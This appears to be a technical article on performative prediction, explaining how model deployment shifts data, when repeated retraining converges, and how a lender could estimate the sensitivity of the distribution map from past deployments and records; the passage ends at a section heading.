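# Estimating how strongly data respond to model updates: measuring the sensitivity of a distribution map

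## How deploying a model changes its data, and when refitting converges

In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data that its owner later uses to evaluate and refit it. In credit scoring, for example, a bank estimates the chance that an applicant will default and charges risky applicants a higher interest rate. The higher rate increases their repayments, so some people default who would otherwise have paid. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes another effect: applicants who learn what the model rewards may change their payment patterns to suit it. Through either effect, the bank's use of the model contributes to the differences between next year's loan records and the ones it used to fit the model.

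The response to a forecast can also make it wrong. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts defeat themselves in this way. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that if the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true after it is published. Their argument proves that such a forecast exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. In machine learning, the usual approach is to refit the model whenever the data change, and it is far from obvious that this ever converges.

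### The distribution map and its sensitivity

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the current formulation of the problem. Here θ denotes the parameters of a model and z one data point, such as an applicant's features and the outcome of the loan. The distribution map D assigns each model θ a distribution D(θ), which the data follow once θ is deployed. The definition doesn't specify how deployment changes the data, so D includes the effects of both higher interest rates and strategic behavior by applicants.

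In repeated retraining, the bank deploys a model θₖ, collects data from D(θₖ), deploys the model with the lowest average loss on those data as θₖ₊₁, and repeats. A stable point is a model that already has the lowest average loss on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns it unchanged.

A one-dimensional example, which Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, used in their experiments, makes this concrete. Suppose the model is a single number θ, the bank's forecast of average arrears per loan in some convenient unit. Actual arrears z follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean 1 + εθ, so each extra unit of forecast arrears adds ε units of real arrears through the interest rate. The bank measures its error by the loss ½(z − θ)². The forecast that minimises this loss on average is the mean of the data,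 so retraining follows the rule

θₖ₊₁ = 1 + εθₖ.

Whether this settles depends on ε, which in the example is just the slope of the response. For a general map, Perdomo and colleagues needed a way to say how far one distribution lies from another, and they chose the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁: the least average distance that one must move probability mass to turn the first distribution into the second. Two normal distributions with equal variance whose means differ by 3 are a distance of 3 apart, since sliding all the mass by 3 is the cheapest way to do it. The sensitivity of the map is the smallest constant ε for which

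W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of models θ and θ′.

In the arrears example, the two means differ by ε|θ − θ′|, so the sensitivity equals the slope when the slope is positive. A sensitivity of zero means the data do not depend on the model, as ordinary supervised learning assumes.

Because ε must cover every pair of models, one pair of similar models that produce very different data is enough to make it large for the whole map. A map with a jump has no finite ε. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. The refitted forecasts then alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists.

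### The convergence theorem

The theorem needs two properties of the loss. It must be γ-strongly convex in the model, which means roughly that the loss curves upward everywhere, with curvature at least γ. It must also be β-smooth in the data: moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss, taken with respect to the model, by at most β. If both hold and ε < γ/β, retraining converges from any starting model to a unique stable point θ_PS, and after k rounds

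‖θₖ − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖.

Each round of refitting multiplies the remaining error by at most εβ/γ, the contraction factor. When this factor is below 1, the error shrinks at what is called a "linear rate" in optimisation. With a factor of 0.5, the error is guaranteed to fall below one per cent of its starting value within seven rounds, while a factor of 0.9 guarantees this only after 44.

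Later attempts to measure sensitivity depend on the proof's assumptions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a compact version in two steps. Let G(θ) be the model produced by retraining on data from D(θ).

1. Hold some candidate model fixed and ask how its average loss gradient differs between D(θ) and D(θ′). Move the mass of one distribution onto the other by the cheapest plan. A piece of mass that travels a distance d changes its gradient by at most βd, so the average gradient changes by at most β times W₁, which is at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
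2. Take G(θ′) as the candidate. It is the best fit on D(θ′), so its average gradient there is zero, and by the first step its average gradient on D(θ) is at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖. Under strong convexity, a point with a gradient of size g lies within g/γ of the minimum. Hence G(θ) and G(θ′) are at most (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖ apart.

So retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, the Banach fixed-point theorem, a standard result about maps that shrink distances, implies that there is a unique stable point and that repeated retraining converges to it.

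The convergence proof uses the Wasserstein distance only in its first step, to bound how far the mean loss gradient shifts between two deployments. The later steps use only this shift. The data can change in many other ways that count towards ε but don't affect the refitted model.

In the arrears example, the gradient is θ − z, so β and γ both equal 1 and the contraction factor is ε. Retraining from an initial forecast of 0 gives the following results.

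| Round | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.368 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 25.96 |

With a slope of 0.5, the forecasts approach the stable point at 2, and the gap halves with each round of retraining. With a slope of 1.2, the forecasts grow without bound, because each round multiplies their distance from the stable point at −5 by 1.2. With a slope of exactly 1, each round adds 1 to the forecast, so there is no stable point.

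A stable model need not be a good one. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) gives an example in which it is the worst available. A feature X equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, the model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θX for some event, and the event then happens with probability 0.5 + εθX. Retraining multiplies θ by ε each round, so for ε below 1 it converges to θ = 0, a model that ignores the feature. The average squared error of a deployed model is 0.25 + (1 − 2ε)θ². When ε exceeds 0.5, 1 − 2ε is negative, so θ = 0 has the largest error of any model. The bank would then do better to publish predictions far from 0.5, because publishing them shifts the outcomes toward them. However, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable point and the best model are close together when ε is small relative to γ, provided the loss does not change too fast with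 the data.

### What happens above the threshold

When ε is above γ/β, retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge, but it does not necessarily diverge. In the table, retraining does diverge at a slope of 1.2, but we can tell this only from the recursion, not from the size of ε.

A small change to the arrears example raises the sensitivity without changing the refitted forecasts. In the new version, the mean is still 1 + 0.5θ, but higher forecasts also spread the arrears out, so that the standard deviation is 1 + 2θ for forecasts of zero or more. The same change in forecast now moves the distribution much further, and the sensitivity rises to about 1.65, well over the threshold of 1. All of the increase comes from the change in spread, which does not affect the mean gradient. The refitted forecast still depends only on the mean, so the bank gets the same forecasts as before: 1, 1.5, 1.75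 and so on towards 2.

Perdomo and colleagues describe their condition as tight, meaning that for any ε at or above γ/β, one can construct a problem with those constants on which retraining fails to converge. No weaker condition on ε, β and γ alone would therefore guarantee convergence. Retraining may still converge for a particular bank and its population even when the condition fails.

Simulations show that the bound can be loose, with retraining converging even when ε is far above the threshold γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues built a credit-scoring simulator from records of 18,357 borrowers, in which applicants shift three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Full retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. A variant that takes a single gradient step per deployment also converged at small ε, although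 none of the values they tried met the stricter cutoff that the theory sets for it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later ran the same simulator at ε = 100, about nine thousand times the threshold of roughly 0.011 calculated on the original data, and still found the stable point by retraining until convergence. Because the simulated applicants follow a simple response rule, these results are weak evidence about real borrowers.

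Refitting can also fail to converge at tiny values of ε if the loss is not strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the model is a number between −1 and 1, the loss is linear in the model, and the outcome equals ε times the deployed model. Each refit jumps to the end of the range with the opposite sign from the last model, so from any start other than 0, the sequence ends up flipping between 1 and −1 for any positive ε. Adding a quadratic penalty to the loss can fix this by raising γ, but it also pulls the fit away from the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) relaxes the requirement slightly. The average loss must be strongly convex on every distribution that can arise, but the loss on single data points need not be.

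Lee and Zrnic also show that when a fraction α of the data comes from a source the model does not affect, the contraction factor falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. Suppose the bank whose forecasts diverged with a slope of 1.2 draws a quarter of its records from a region where its scores have no effect and arrears average 1. Its rule becomes θₖ₊₁ = 1 + 0.9θₖ, and the forecasts now converge slowly to 10.

### A map without memory

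So far D(θ) has depended only on the current model. Perdomo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, requiring that deploying the same model at two different times produce the same distribution. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe it as an environment that always reacts as if the current model were the first one deployed. Real borrowers probably violate this assumption. Someone who closed two credit cards to get a better score from last year's model does not reopen them on the day the bank replaces it, and a default caused by a high interest rate may come three years after the loan. Researchers have extended the theory to populations with memory, and these extensions have their own conditions. The assumption matters for measurement because a change in the data after a deployment may be a delayed reaction to the previous model, or may be unrelated to either model.

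### The same loop in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for tuning language models to human preferences, can contain such a loop. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward model φ that scores outputs in line with those comparisons. They then train the language model, called the policy, to score well under φ, with a penalty of weight λ that keeps it near a reference model. Training changes the policy's outputs, so if the developers collect fresh comparisons of those outputs and refit φ, they are fitting the reward model to data it helped produce. Here φ takes the place of θ, and the distribution map runs from a reward model, through policy training, to the next batch of preference data. How strongly each part of that chain responds is a separate question.

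### The missing number

Of the three quantities in the contraction factor, β and γ come from the loss, which the bank chooses and can inspect. The sensitivity ε is harder to determine because it depends on how borrowers respond to the model. Changing units doesn't help, since Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that rescaling θ also changes β and γ and leaves εβ/γ the same. In the simulator, the researchers knew ε because they had written the applicants' response rule themselves. Outside a simulator, Perdomo and colleagues expect whoever deploys the model not to know the distribution map, but their theorem assumes a bound on how fast that map can change. That bound must hold for every pair of models the bank might deploy, while the bank sees only finite samples, with estimation error, from the models it has deployed.

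## What a limited number of deployments can show about sensitivity

Suppose the bank has deployed a few models and kept the loan records from each. Assume for now that the records change only in response to the models, so the only difficulties are statistical. The bank must first decide what it wants to estimate, because at least four different numbers describe how strongly the data respond.

A variant of the arrears example shows the difference between them. Mean arrears are 1 at a forecast of 0 and rise by 0.3 per unit of forecast, except between forecasts of 2 and 2.5, where they rise by 1.4 per unit because the bank moves borrowers onto a much more expensive tariff. The variance stays at 1, and retraining converges to a stable point at about 1.43 from any starting forecast.

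- The worst-case constant ε is 1.4, the steepest slope anywhere on the map.
- The local slope at the current model is 0.3 if the bank has reached the stable point.
- The average effect over past updates depends on which updates the bank made. If it once cut its forecast from 3 to 1, mean arrears fell from 2.45 to 1.3, or 0.575 per unit.
- The contraction factor εβ/γ is also 1.4, because β and γ both equal 1 here. The bank can study it by watching how far the refitted models move, without measuring how far the data do.

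The convergence theorem uses ε because it guarantees convergence from every starting model. If refits respond to small changes near a stable point with a slope below 1, that local slope guarantees convergence only from starting models close enough to the point. The average effect is a natural way to describe what past updates did to borrowers, but it can be small even when the response is steep over part of the range of models.

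### Why the records bound sensitivity only from below

Suppose the bank has deployed forecasts of 0, 1 and 2 to so many borrowers that it knows the mean arrears exactly, and they are 1, 1.6 and 2.2. A straight line with slope 0.6 fits these numbers. So does a staircase that is flat except for a rise of 0.6, over an interval of width 0.01, between each pair of neighboring forecasts. The slope on each rise is 60, and a narrower rise would be steeper still. The bank can therefore conclude that ε is at least 0.6, but it can't set an upper bound.

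Staircase-shaped distribution maps are a realistic worry. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), discontinuous maps commonly arise when decision-makers act on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. For example, if a bank sets one lending rate for a whole region based on whether the region's forecast exceeds a cut-off, a tiny change in the forecast can change the rate for every borrower there.

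Additional deployments can raise the lower bound. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, gives a way to compute one from noisy data. He considers a simulation whose average output varies with its input, which matches the bank's problem if forecasts are the inputs and arrears the outputs. For each candidate constant, the method looks for a function that is no steeper than the candidate and passes close enough to the sample means. The smallest candidate that allows such a function is a lower confidence bound, and it approaches the true constant as the number of tested inputs grows. Keslin says that no upper bound is possible while some inputs remain untested. He also suggests relaxing the confidence level until the lower bound tends to overshoot the true constant, then using it as a rough upper bound. The bank shouldn't rely on this, because the relaxed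 bound accounts only for noise in the sample means and could miss a staircase between two tested forecasts.

The search is harder for models with many parameters, as *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows for functions in general. Suppose borrowers respond to only one of a model's 100 parameters. An update of length 1 in a random direction typically changes that parameter by about 0.1, so the measured response is about a tenth of the true ε.

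An upper bound needs an assumption from outside the data. If the bank assumes that the slope of the response changes by at most M per unit of forecast, then between two forecasts a distance h apart, the slope exceeds its average by at most Mh/2. With M = 0.2 and tests at 0, 1 and 2, the slope in that range is at most 0.7, so the convergence condition holds there. With M = 1 the limit is 1.1, and the same measurements can't show whether the condition holds. In *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*, Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011) prove a version for functions of many variables. They divide the range of each variable into m bins and compare average values in neighbouring bins. The largest slope they find lies between L − 7M/m and L, where L is the true maximum slope. But the number of bins is m to the power of the number of variables, so ten bins per variable means a hundred bins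 for two variables and ten billion for ten. A parametric model of the response is a stronger assumption but needs far fewer deployments. If mean arrears are linear in the forecast, for example, two forecasts determine the slope everywhere.

Another option is to ignore short distances. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) defines a constant that counts only changes over a chosen distance or more, and bounds it using the range of the function. For example, if mean arrears always lie between 1 and 3, the ratio for any two forecasts at least 4 apart can't exceed 0.5. Steps of 4 or more between refits must then shrink, but the bound gives little information about shorter steps.

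The lack of an upper bound matters in practice. The algorithm in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) takes ε as an input and uses it, along with records collected under other models, to bound the loss of models that nobody has deployed. It can then rule out bad models without trying them. A bank that used the largest ratio it had seen in place of ε could get bounds that are too narrow and discard a good model.

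### Measuring the change between two deployments

The sensitivity ratio is the measured distance between two batches of data divided by the distance between the two models that produced them. If the bank knew both distributions exactly, the ratio would be a valid lower bound on ε. With finite samples, the empirical Wasserstein distance tends to be too large, because it includes random differences between the batches as well as any real shift in the distribution.

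The bias appears even in one dimension. Two batches of 1,000 draws from the same normal distribution with variance 1 are about 0.06 apart on average. If the two models differ by 0.1, the sensitivity ratio is about 0.6 even though the borrowers haven't responded.

The problem is much worse in high dimension. According to *Statistical optimal transport* (2024), the typical distance between a distribution on the unit cube and a sample of n points from it shrinks like 1/√n in one dimension, but only like n^(−1/d) when the dimension d is 3 or more, and no better rate holds in general. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) also finds that the rate is exactly n^(−1/d) for genuinely d-dimensional data. Comparing two samples at most doubles the expected error, according to *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018). For a bank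 with ten features per applicant, going from a thousand records to a million would only halve the error.

One way to handle noise is to subtract the most it could have contributed. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) does this for slopes between noisy measurements. It subtracts twice the noise bound from the difference between two measured values, then divides by the distance between the inputs, increasing that distance if the inputs are noisy too. The result is still a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. With ten features, though, the allowance for noise in the Wasserstein distance would usually be larger than the effect being measured.

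A better approach is to estimate a lower bound on the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁. *Statistical optimal transport* derives a second definition of W₁ from the first, using 1-Lipschitz functions. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most one unit when a data point moves by one unit. W₁ is the largest difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's means under the two distributions. The shift in the mean of any one such function, say an applicant's monthly income in the units of the data, is therefore a lower bound on W₁. The error in estimating this shift shrinks like 1/√n, whatever the number of features. The bank must choose the function before looking at the data, or choose it on one half of the records and measure the shift on the other half. Searching for the largest shift on the same records used to measure it would reintroduce the bias.

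For retraining, the best quantity to measure is the loss gradient. As in the first step of the convergence proof, the mean gradient at any fixed model φ shifts between two deployments by at most β times the W₁ distance between their data distributions. Dividing the measured shift by β‖θ − θ′‖ therefore gives a lower bound on ε. If the bank sets φ to the model it would refit on data from D(θ′) and divides by γ‖θ − θ′‖ instead, it gets an upper limit on how much refitting multiplied the distance between these two models. In the earlier example where higher forecasts also spread the arrears out, this limit would be 0.5, the slope that governs the refits, rather than the much larger ε. A bank that changes its loss has to measure again, because the gradient depends on the loss.

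*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) defines sensitivity through the change in prediction error, so it also avoids measuring the distribution shift directly. Average error is easy to compute but can stay the same despite a shift that matters. Suppose mean arrears move from 1.5 to 2.5 with the variance unchanged. A forecast of 2 has the same average squared error before and after, but the refitted forecast rises by one unit.

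The bank may first want to know whether anything changed. Statisticians often test this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel, which is a formula for how similar two data points are, defines a family of smooth functions. The MMD is the largest difference between the two batches in the mean of any function in that family whose size is at most 1. To test for a change, the bank can pool the two batches, reshuffle the records between them many times, and count how often the reshuffled MMD exceeds the original. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the test will detect any change given enough data.

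The MMD doesn't have the Wasserstein distance's problem with dimension, as *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning* (2021) explains, but it is a poor substitute for W₁ in the sensitivity ratio. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, σ times the MMD is a lower bound on W₁, so a large MMD implies a large W₁. But a small MMD doesn't guarantee a small W₁, because for a rich class of distributions, any upper bound on W₁ in terms of the MMD is very weak at best. In ten dimensions, ignoring constants, W₁ could be about 0.4 when the MMD is 0.01.

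### Large updates and small ones

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends as much on the distance between the two models as on the number of records. In the linear example, with a true slope of 0.6 and 1,000 records per deployment, the difference between two sample means has a standard error of √(2/1000), or about 0.045, which gives a 95% margin of 0.09. Dividing this margin by the size of the update gives the margin for the slope.

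| Distance between models | Estimated slope with 1,000 records each | Records per deployment for a margin of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 ± 0.09 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 ± 0.18 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 100,000 |

The bank can rule out both a slope of 0 and a slope of 1 when its two models are 1 apart, but neither when they are 0.1 apart. With the closer models, it would need 100 times as much data to estimate the slope as precisely. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that each deployment period, such as a week, yields a fixed number of records. At 1,000 records a week, the bank would have to deploy each of the closer models for 100 weeks.

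A larger update reduces the effect of sampling noise, but it measures the average slope over a longer interval, which may differ from the slope at the current model. If the slope can change by 0.2 per unit of forecast, the difference is at most 0.1 times the size of the update. With 1,000 records per deployment, the combined worst-case error is smallest for an update of about 0.94, where curvature and sampling noise each contribute about 0.09. With more records, the best update is smaller, which reduces the error from curvature but offsets part of the reduction in sampling noise. Halving the combined error therefore requires sixteen times as many records.

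*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) observes that deploying a new model often costs far more than collecting data, which favors a few deployments with many records each. Large updates can also make later records a worse guide to the population by changing borrowers' behavior. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on how well a model fitted to a sample will do on the population when either the sample or the population may react to the model. In their case study of German job seekers, the bound gets looser as more people are sent to job training on the basis of predictions. This result concerns generalization rather than estimating ε, but it is another reason not to make updates large just to measure the response.

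### Checking successive refits

A bank that retrains regularly already has some evidence about the contraction factor in its list of past models. Under the theorem's assumptions, refitting multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. It turns the consecutive models θₖ₋₁ and θₖ into θₖ and θₖ₊₁, so

‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖ / ‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖ ≤ εβ/γ.

The distance between two consecutive models, divided by the distance between the previous two, is a lower bound on the contraction factor, so three consecutive models are enough to compute one. If the refits are exact, meaning that the bank has unlimited data and minimises the loss perfectly, a single ratio above 1 proves that the condition εβ/γ < 1 fails, provided the theorem's other assumptions hold, including that the map has no memory.

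In the example with the expensive tariff, retraining from a forecast of 3 gives the following steps.

| Refit | Forecast | Step length | Ratio to the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | | |
| 1 | 2.45 | 0.55 | |
| 2 | 2.23 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.922 | 0.308 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.577 | 0.345 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.473 | 0.104 | 0.30 |

The ratio of 1.40 correctly shows that the condition fails, although the forecasts still converge to 1.43. If the bank had started from a forecast of 1, it would have got ratios of 0.3 at every round and never come near the steep part of the map. So ratios below 1 among the models the bank has deployed don't guarantee ratios below 1 among other models.

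Real refits use finite samples, and this limits the check most severely near a stable point. In the linear example with a slope of 0.6, retraining starts from 0 and moves towards the stable point at 2.5. Without noise, the step lengths would be 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, and the eighth would be 0.028. But with 1,000 records per round, each refitted forecast has a random error with standard deviation 0.032. After about eight rounds, most of the movement is noise, and the ratio of each step's length to the previous one exceeds 1 about half the time. The same would happen with any slope at which retraining settles, including 0.

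Perdomo and colleagues find the same limit in their finite-sample theorem. Retraining gets within a distance δ of the stable point and stays there, but they can't guarantee that each further round brings it closer. The theorem requires a stricter condition, ε < γ/(2β), and a sample size that grows like (1/(εδ))^m, where m is the dimension of the data. With εδ = 0.1 and ten-dimensional data, that is about ten billion records per round, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The sample size grows this quickly with dimension because their proof controls the error in the whole distribution in Wasserstein distance, and in high dimension that error shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

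The refitted models themselves can behave much better. Rodemann and colleagues cite a central limit theorem for repeated retraining, under which the error in each refitted model is approximately normal and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) supports this in simulations of a map much like the arrears example, with 10,000 records per round. However, the simulations used sensitivities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, all well below the threshold of 1, and a warning would matter most near that threshold.

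A regression makes better use of the same history. The bank fits θₖ₊₁ = a + bθₖ to all its rounds and uses b as its estimate of the slope. It knows each deployed model exactly, including the noise from fitting it, so the only error is in the new refit. In the linear example, ten refits starting from 0 give a slope of 0.6 ± 0.03, and almost all of that precision comes from the large early steps. If the bank starts at the stable point instead, ten refits give a margin of about 0.5, and the estimate tends to be too low. Larger samples don't help there because they shrink the model's movements along with the errors, so the bank would need more rounds or a deliberate larger change.

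With several parameters, b becomes a matrix. A ten-parameter model needs at least eleven refits for the regression to have a unique solution, and more for a reliable one. The regression also assumes that the response is roughly linear over the range of models the bank has deployed, so it would average over the expensive tariff rather than detect it.

### Changes that the model did not cause

Loan records also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the distribution map represents only the effect of deployment. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls the other changes intrinsic concept drift, which can be sudden, gradual or seasonal. A comparison of records before and after a deployment includes all of this drift in the measured response.

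Suppose the bank raises its forecast by 0.1, which adds 0.06 to mean arrears, while a recession adds another 0.05. The before-and-after ratio is then 1.1 instead of 0.6, and the bank would wrongly conclude that its convergence condition fails. With an update of 1, the same recession would change the ratio only from 0.6 to 0.65. Collecting more records reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the bias from drift, and the extra time lets more drift build up. Drift also distorts the refit check. If arrears rise by 0.05 every round for outside reasons and borrowers ignore the forecast, the refits move by 0.05 every round, so the ratio of successive steps is exactly 1 even though the true sensitivity is 0.

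Measuring quickly reduces drift but can miss a slow response. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) gives the example of loan applicants who need time to open new credit lines, so the data move gradually towards their final distribution after a deployment. A bank that compared only the first week of records under each model would underestimate the effect.

The usual remedy for drift is to run both models at the same time and assign applicants to them at random. If the recession doesn't change how borrowers respond, it raises arrears by the same amount in both groups, and the difference between them is still 0.06. The bank also loses no precision, because two weeks with half the applicants on each model yield as many records per model as one week on each in turn. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) applies this kind of A/B comparison to outcome performativity, where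 a prediction changes the outcome but not the features. Its test runs while the data are still being labelled, before anyone trains or deploys a model, and has bounds on the number of samples it needs. The test detects whether predictions affect a yes-or-no outcome, but it doesn't estimate ε.

Running models side by side works only if the model assigned to one person doesn't affect anyone else's data. Borrowers may violate this condition by telling each other which payment patterns earn a better score. The problem is worse with traffic forecasts, because drivers who follow different forecasts share the same roads. Both groups then face the same congestion, so the comparison can show almost no difference even when switching everyone to the new forecast would change traffic a great deal.

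## Estimating the effect of predictions from records of past deployments

A bank that can't assign applicants to models at random may still have records of past loans, each with the applicant's features, the model's prediction and any arrears that followed. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when such records are enough to work out how the same applicants would have responded to a different model.

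Their causal graph for outcome performativity has three variables: the features X, the prediction Ŷ and the outcome Y. An arrow runs from X to Ŷ because the model computes the prediction from the features. Another runs from X to Y because applicants with heavy debts fall behind more often at any interest rate. The last runs from Ŷ to Y because the bank uses the prediction to set the rate. As equations:

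Ŷ = f(X)

Y = g(X, Ŷ) + noise

The noise has mean zero, and the features follow the same distribution whichever model the bank deploys. A new model can therefore affect an applicant only by changing that applicant's own prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the navigation example, where drivers share the same roads, doesn't easily fit this pattern.

The quantity to estimate is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

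the expected outcome for someone with features x if the bank set the prediction to ŷ. The "do" distinguishes this from the average outcome among people who happened to receive the prediction ŷ. The bank forecasts high arrears for indebted applicants, who would have had high arrears anyway, so forecasts and arrears rise together even if interest rates have no effect. For this reason, *Actions Have Consequences* rejects a test for outcome performativity that merely compares outcomes across recorded predictions.

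M stays the same when the bank changes its model, so once the bank knows M, it can evaluate a new model without deploying it, by computing the new model's prediction for each past applicant and using M to find the expected outcome. To estimate M, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues fit an ordinary regression on the features and the recorded prediction. They call this method "predicting from predictions".

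### Why one deterministic model is not enough

Suppose the only feature x is an applicant's debt, and the bank's model predicts arrears of 2x. Here are two ways in which average arrears could depend on debt and on the prediction:

A: average arrears = x + 0.5ŷ

B: average arrears = 2x

Since ŷ was always 2x, both rules give average arrears of 2x and fit the records perfectly. They give different averages for a new model that predicts 3x, 2.5x under rule A and 2x under rule B. Any slope a fits the records, because (2 − 2a)x + aŷ equals 2x whenever ŷ = 2x. With a slope of 0.5, retraining from a nearby model would return to 2x, and with a slope of 1.2 it would move away. The bank can't tell from its records which of these is true, however many it has.

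Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this happens with every deterministic model if nothing more is known about g. A function that ignores the prediction and returns M(x, f(x)) fits the records exactly as well as M. The records contain only one value of ŷ for any given x, which statisticians call a lack of overlap. The effect is therefore not identified, meaning that even infinitely many records would not determine it. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) distinguishes identification from estimation, which concerns how precisely a finite number of records can determine an effect. The problem is common in practice because risk predictions are often deterministic functions of a person's recorded characteristics, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

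Even then, the bank can sometimes narrow the answer to a range, which is called partial identification. Suppose it knows from lenders that don't use such forecasts that each unit of debt directly adds between 0.8 and 1.6 units of arrears. The direct effect and the effect through the prediction must add up to 2, and the prediction rises by 2 per unit of debt, so the slope a must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. This range is enough to show that retraining converges in this example, but it is only as reliable as the evidence from the other lenders.

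### Three ways to identify the effect

The most direct solution is randomness in the predictions. If applicants with the same features received different predictions by chance, the difference in their average outcomes is the effect of the prediction. The records then identify M for every combination of features and prediction that could have occurred. To evaluate a new model, the bank needs the new model's prediction for each applicant to be one that the old model could have produced for that applicant, a condition that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call output overlap. Some systems already randomise their predictions, for example by adding noise to protect privacy. Noise that can take any value identifies M everywhere, while bounded noise identifies it only near the old predictions. A bank could also add noise deliberately, but that would mean setting interest rates partly at random, which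 Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say lending regulations currently rule out.

Randomness elsewhere in the process can also help estimate the effect of predictions. If predictions affect people only through a yes-or-no decision, random variation in that decision is enough. Errors in measuring the features are another source of variation. A student's college performance depends on ability, but a model may predict it from a test score that measures ability with error, so equally able students get different predictions. Using this variation requires knowing how the measurement errors behave.

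The second route works with a deterministic model, provided that the model is more complex than the direct effect of the features. Suppose the bank knows that the direct effect of debt on arrears and the effect of the prediction are both linear, but its deployed model is curved, with f(x) = x + 0.2x². If the true response is x + 0.5ŷ, average arrears in the records are 1.5x + 0.1x². The direct effect of debt has no curvature, so all of the curvature in arrears must have come through the prediction. Dividing the x² coefficient for arrears, 0.1, by the model's x² coefficient, 0.2, gives the correct slope of 0.5.

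Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove this more generally, assuming that the direct effect of the features belongs to a known class of functions, such as straight lines, and that the deployed model is not a multiple of any function in that class. They call such a model overparameterized. They argue that modern models often meet this condition because they are flexible and there is little reason for the direct effect to have the same shape as the effect of the prediction.

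The bank can't use the same records to check its assumption about the direct effect. If debt itself adds 0.12x² to arrears, the total curvature is 0.22, and the bank estimates a slope of 1.1 instead of 0.5. It would then conclude that retraining diverges when it actually converges.

Retraining also tends to remove the curvature that this method relies on. If the direct effect is a straight line and the bank refits a flexible model to unlimited data, each refit replaces the old model f(x) with x + 0.5f(x), which halves the curvature. After ten refits, the curvature has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.0002. At the stable point the model is exactly 2x, as in the example above, and the prediction's effect is no longer identified. More generally, when the prediction acts linearly, a stable model that fits the average outcome perfectly is a multiple of the direct effect. A bank that has retrained to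 convergence therefore can't use this method on its latest records alone.

Keeping the records from earlier rounds solves this problem but brings back the problem of drift. Under the curved model, an applicant with x = 1 received a prediction of 1.2 and had average arrears of 1.6. After one refit, similar applicants received a prediction of 1.6 and had average arrears of 1.8. Dividing the 0.2 rise in arrears by the 0.4 rise in the prediction gives the slope of 0.5 without any assumption about the direct effect. But a recession that added 0.05 to arrears in the second round would raise the estimate to 0.625.

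The third route uses discrete predictions, such as "low risk" and "high risk". Suppose that, within each category, arrears rise by 0.4 per unit of debt, and they jump by 0.3 at the debt level where the category changes. Everyone within a category gets the same prediction, so the gradual rise must be the direct effect of debt. If that effect is smooth, the jump must be the effect of the category. To conclude that the effect is 0.3 for every applicant, the bank also has to assume that the effects of features and prediction add up. If the high-risk rate does more harm to people with larger debts, 0.3 is correct only for applicants near the threshold. The threshold designs that economists use to evaluate policies have the same limitation.

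All three methods are least reliable for large changes to the model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using the estimates to guide small updates and then collecting new records.

### Simulations with census data

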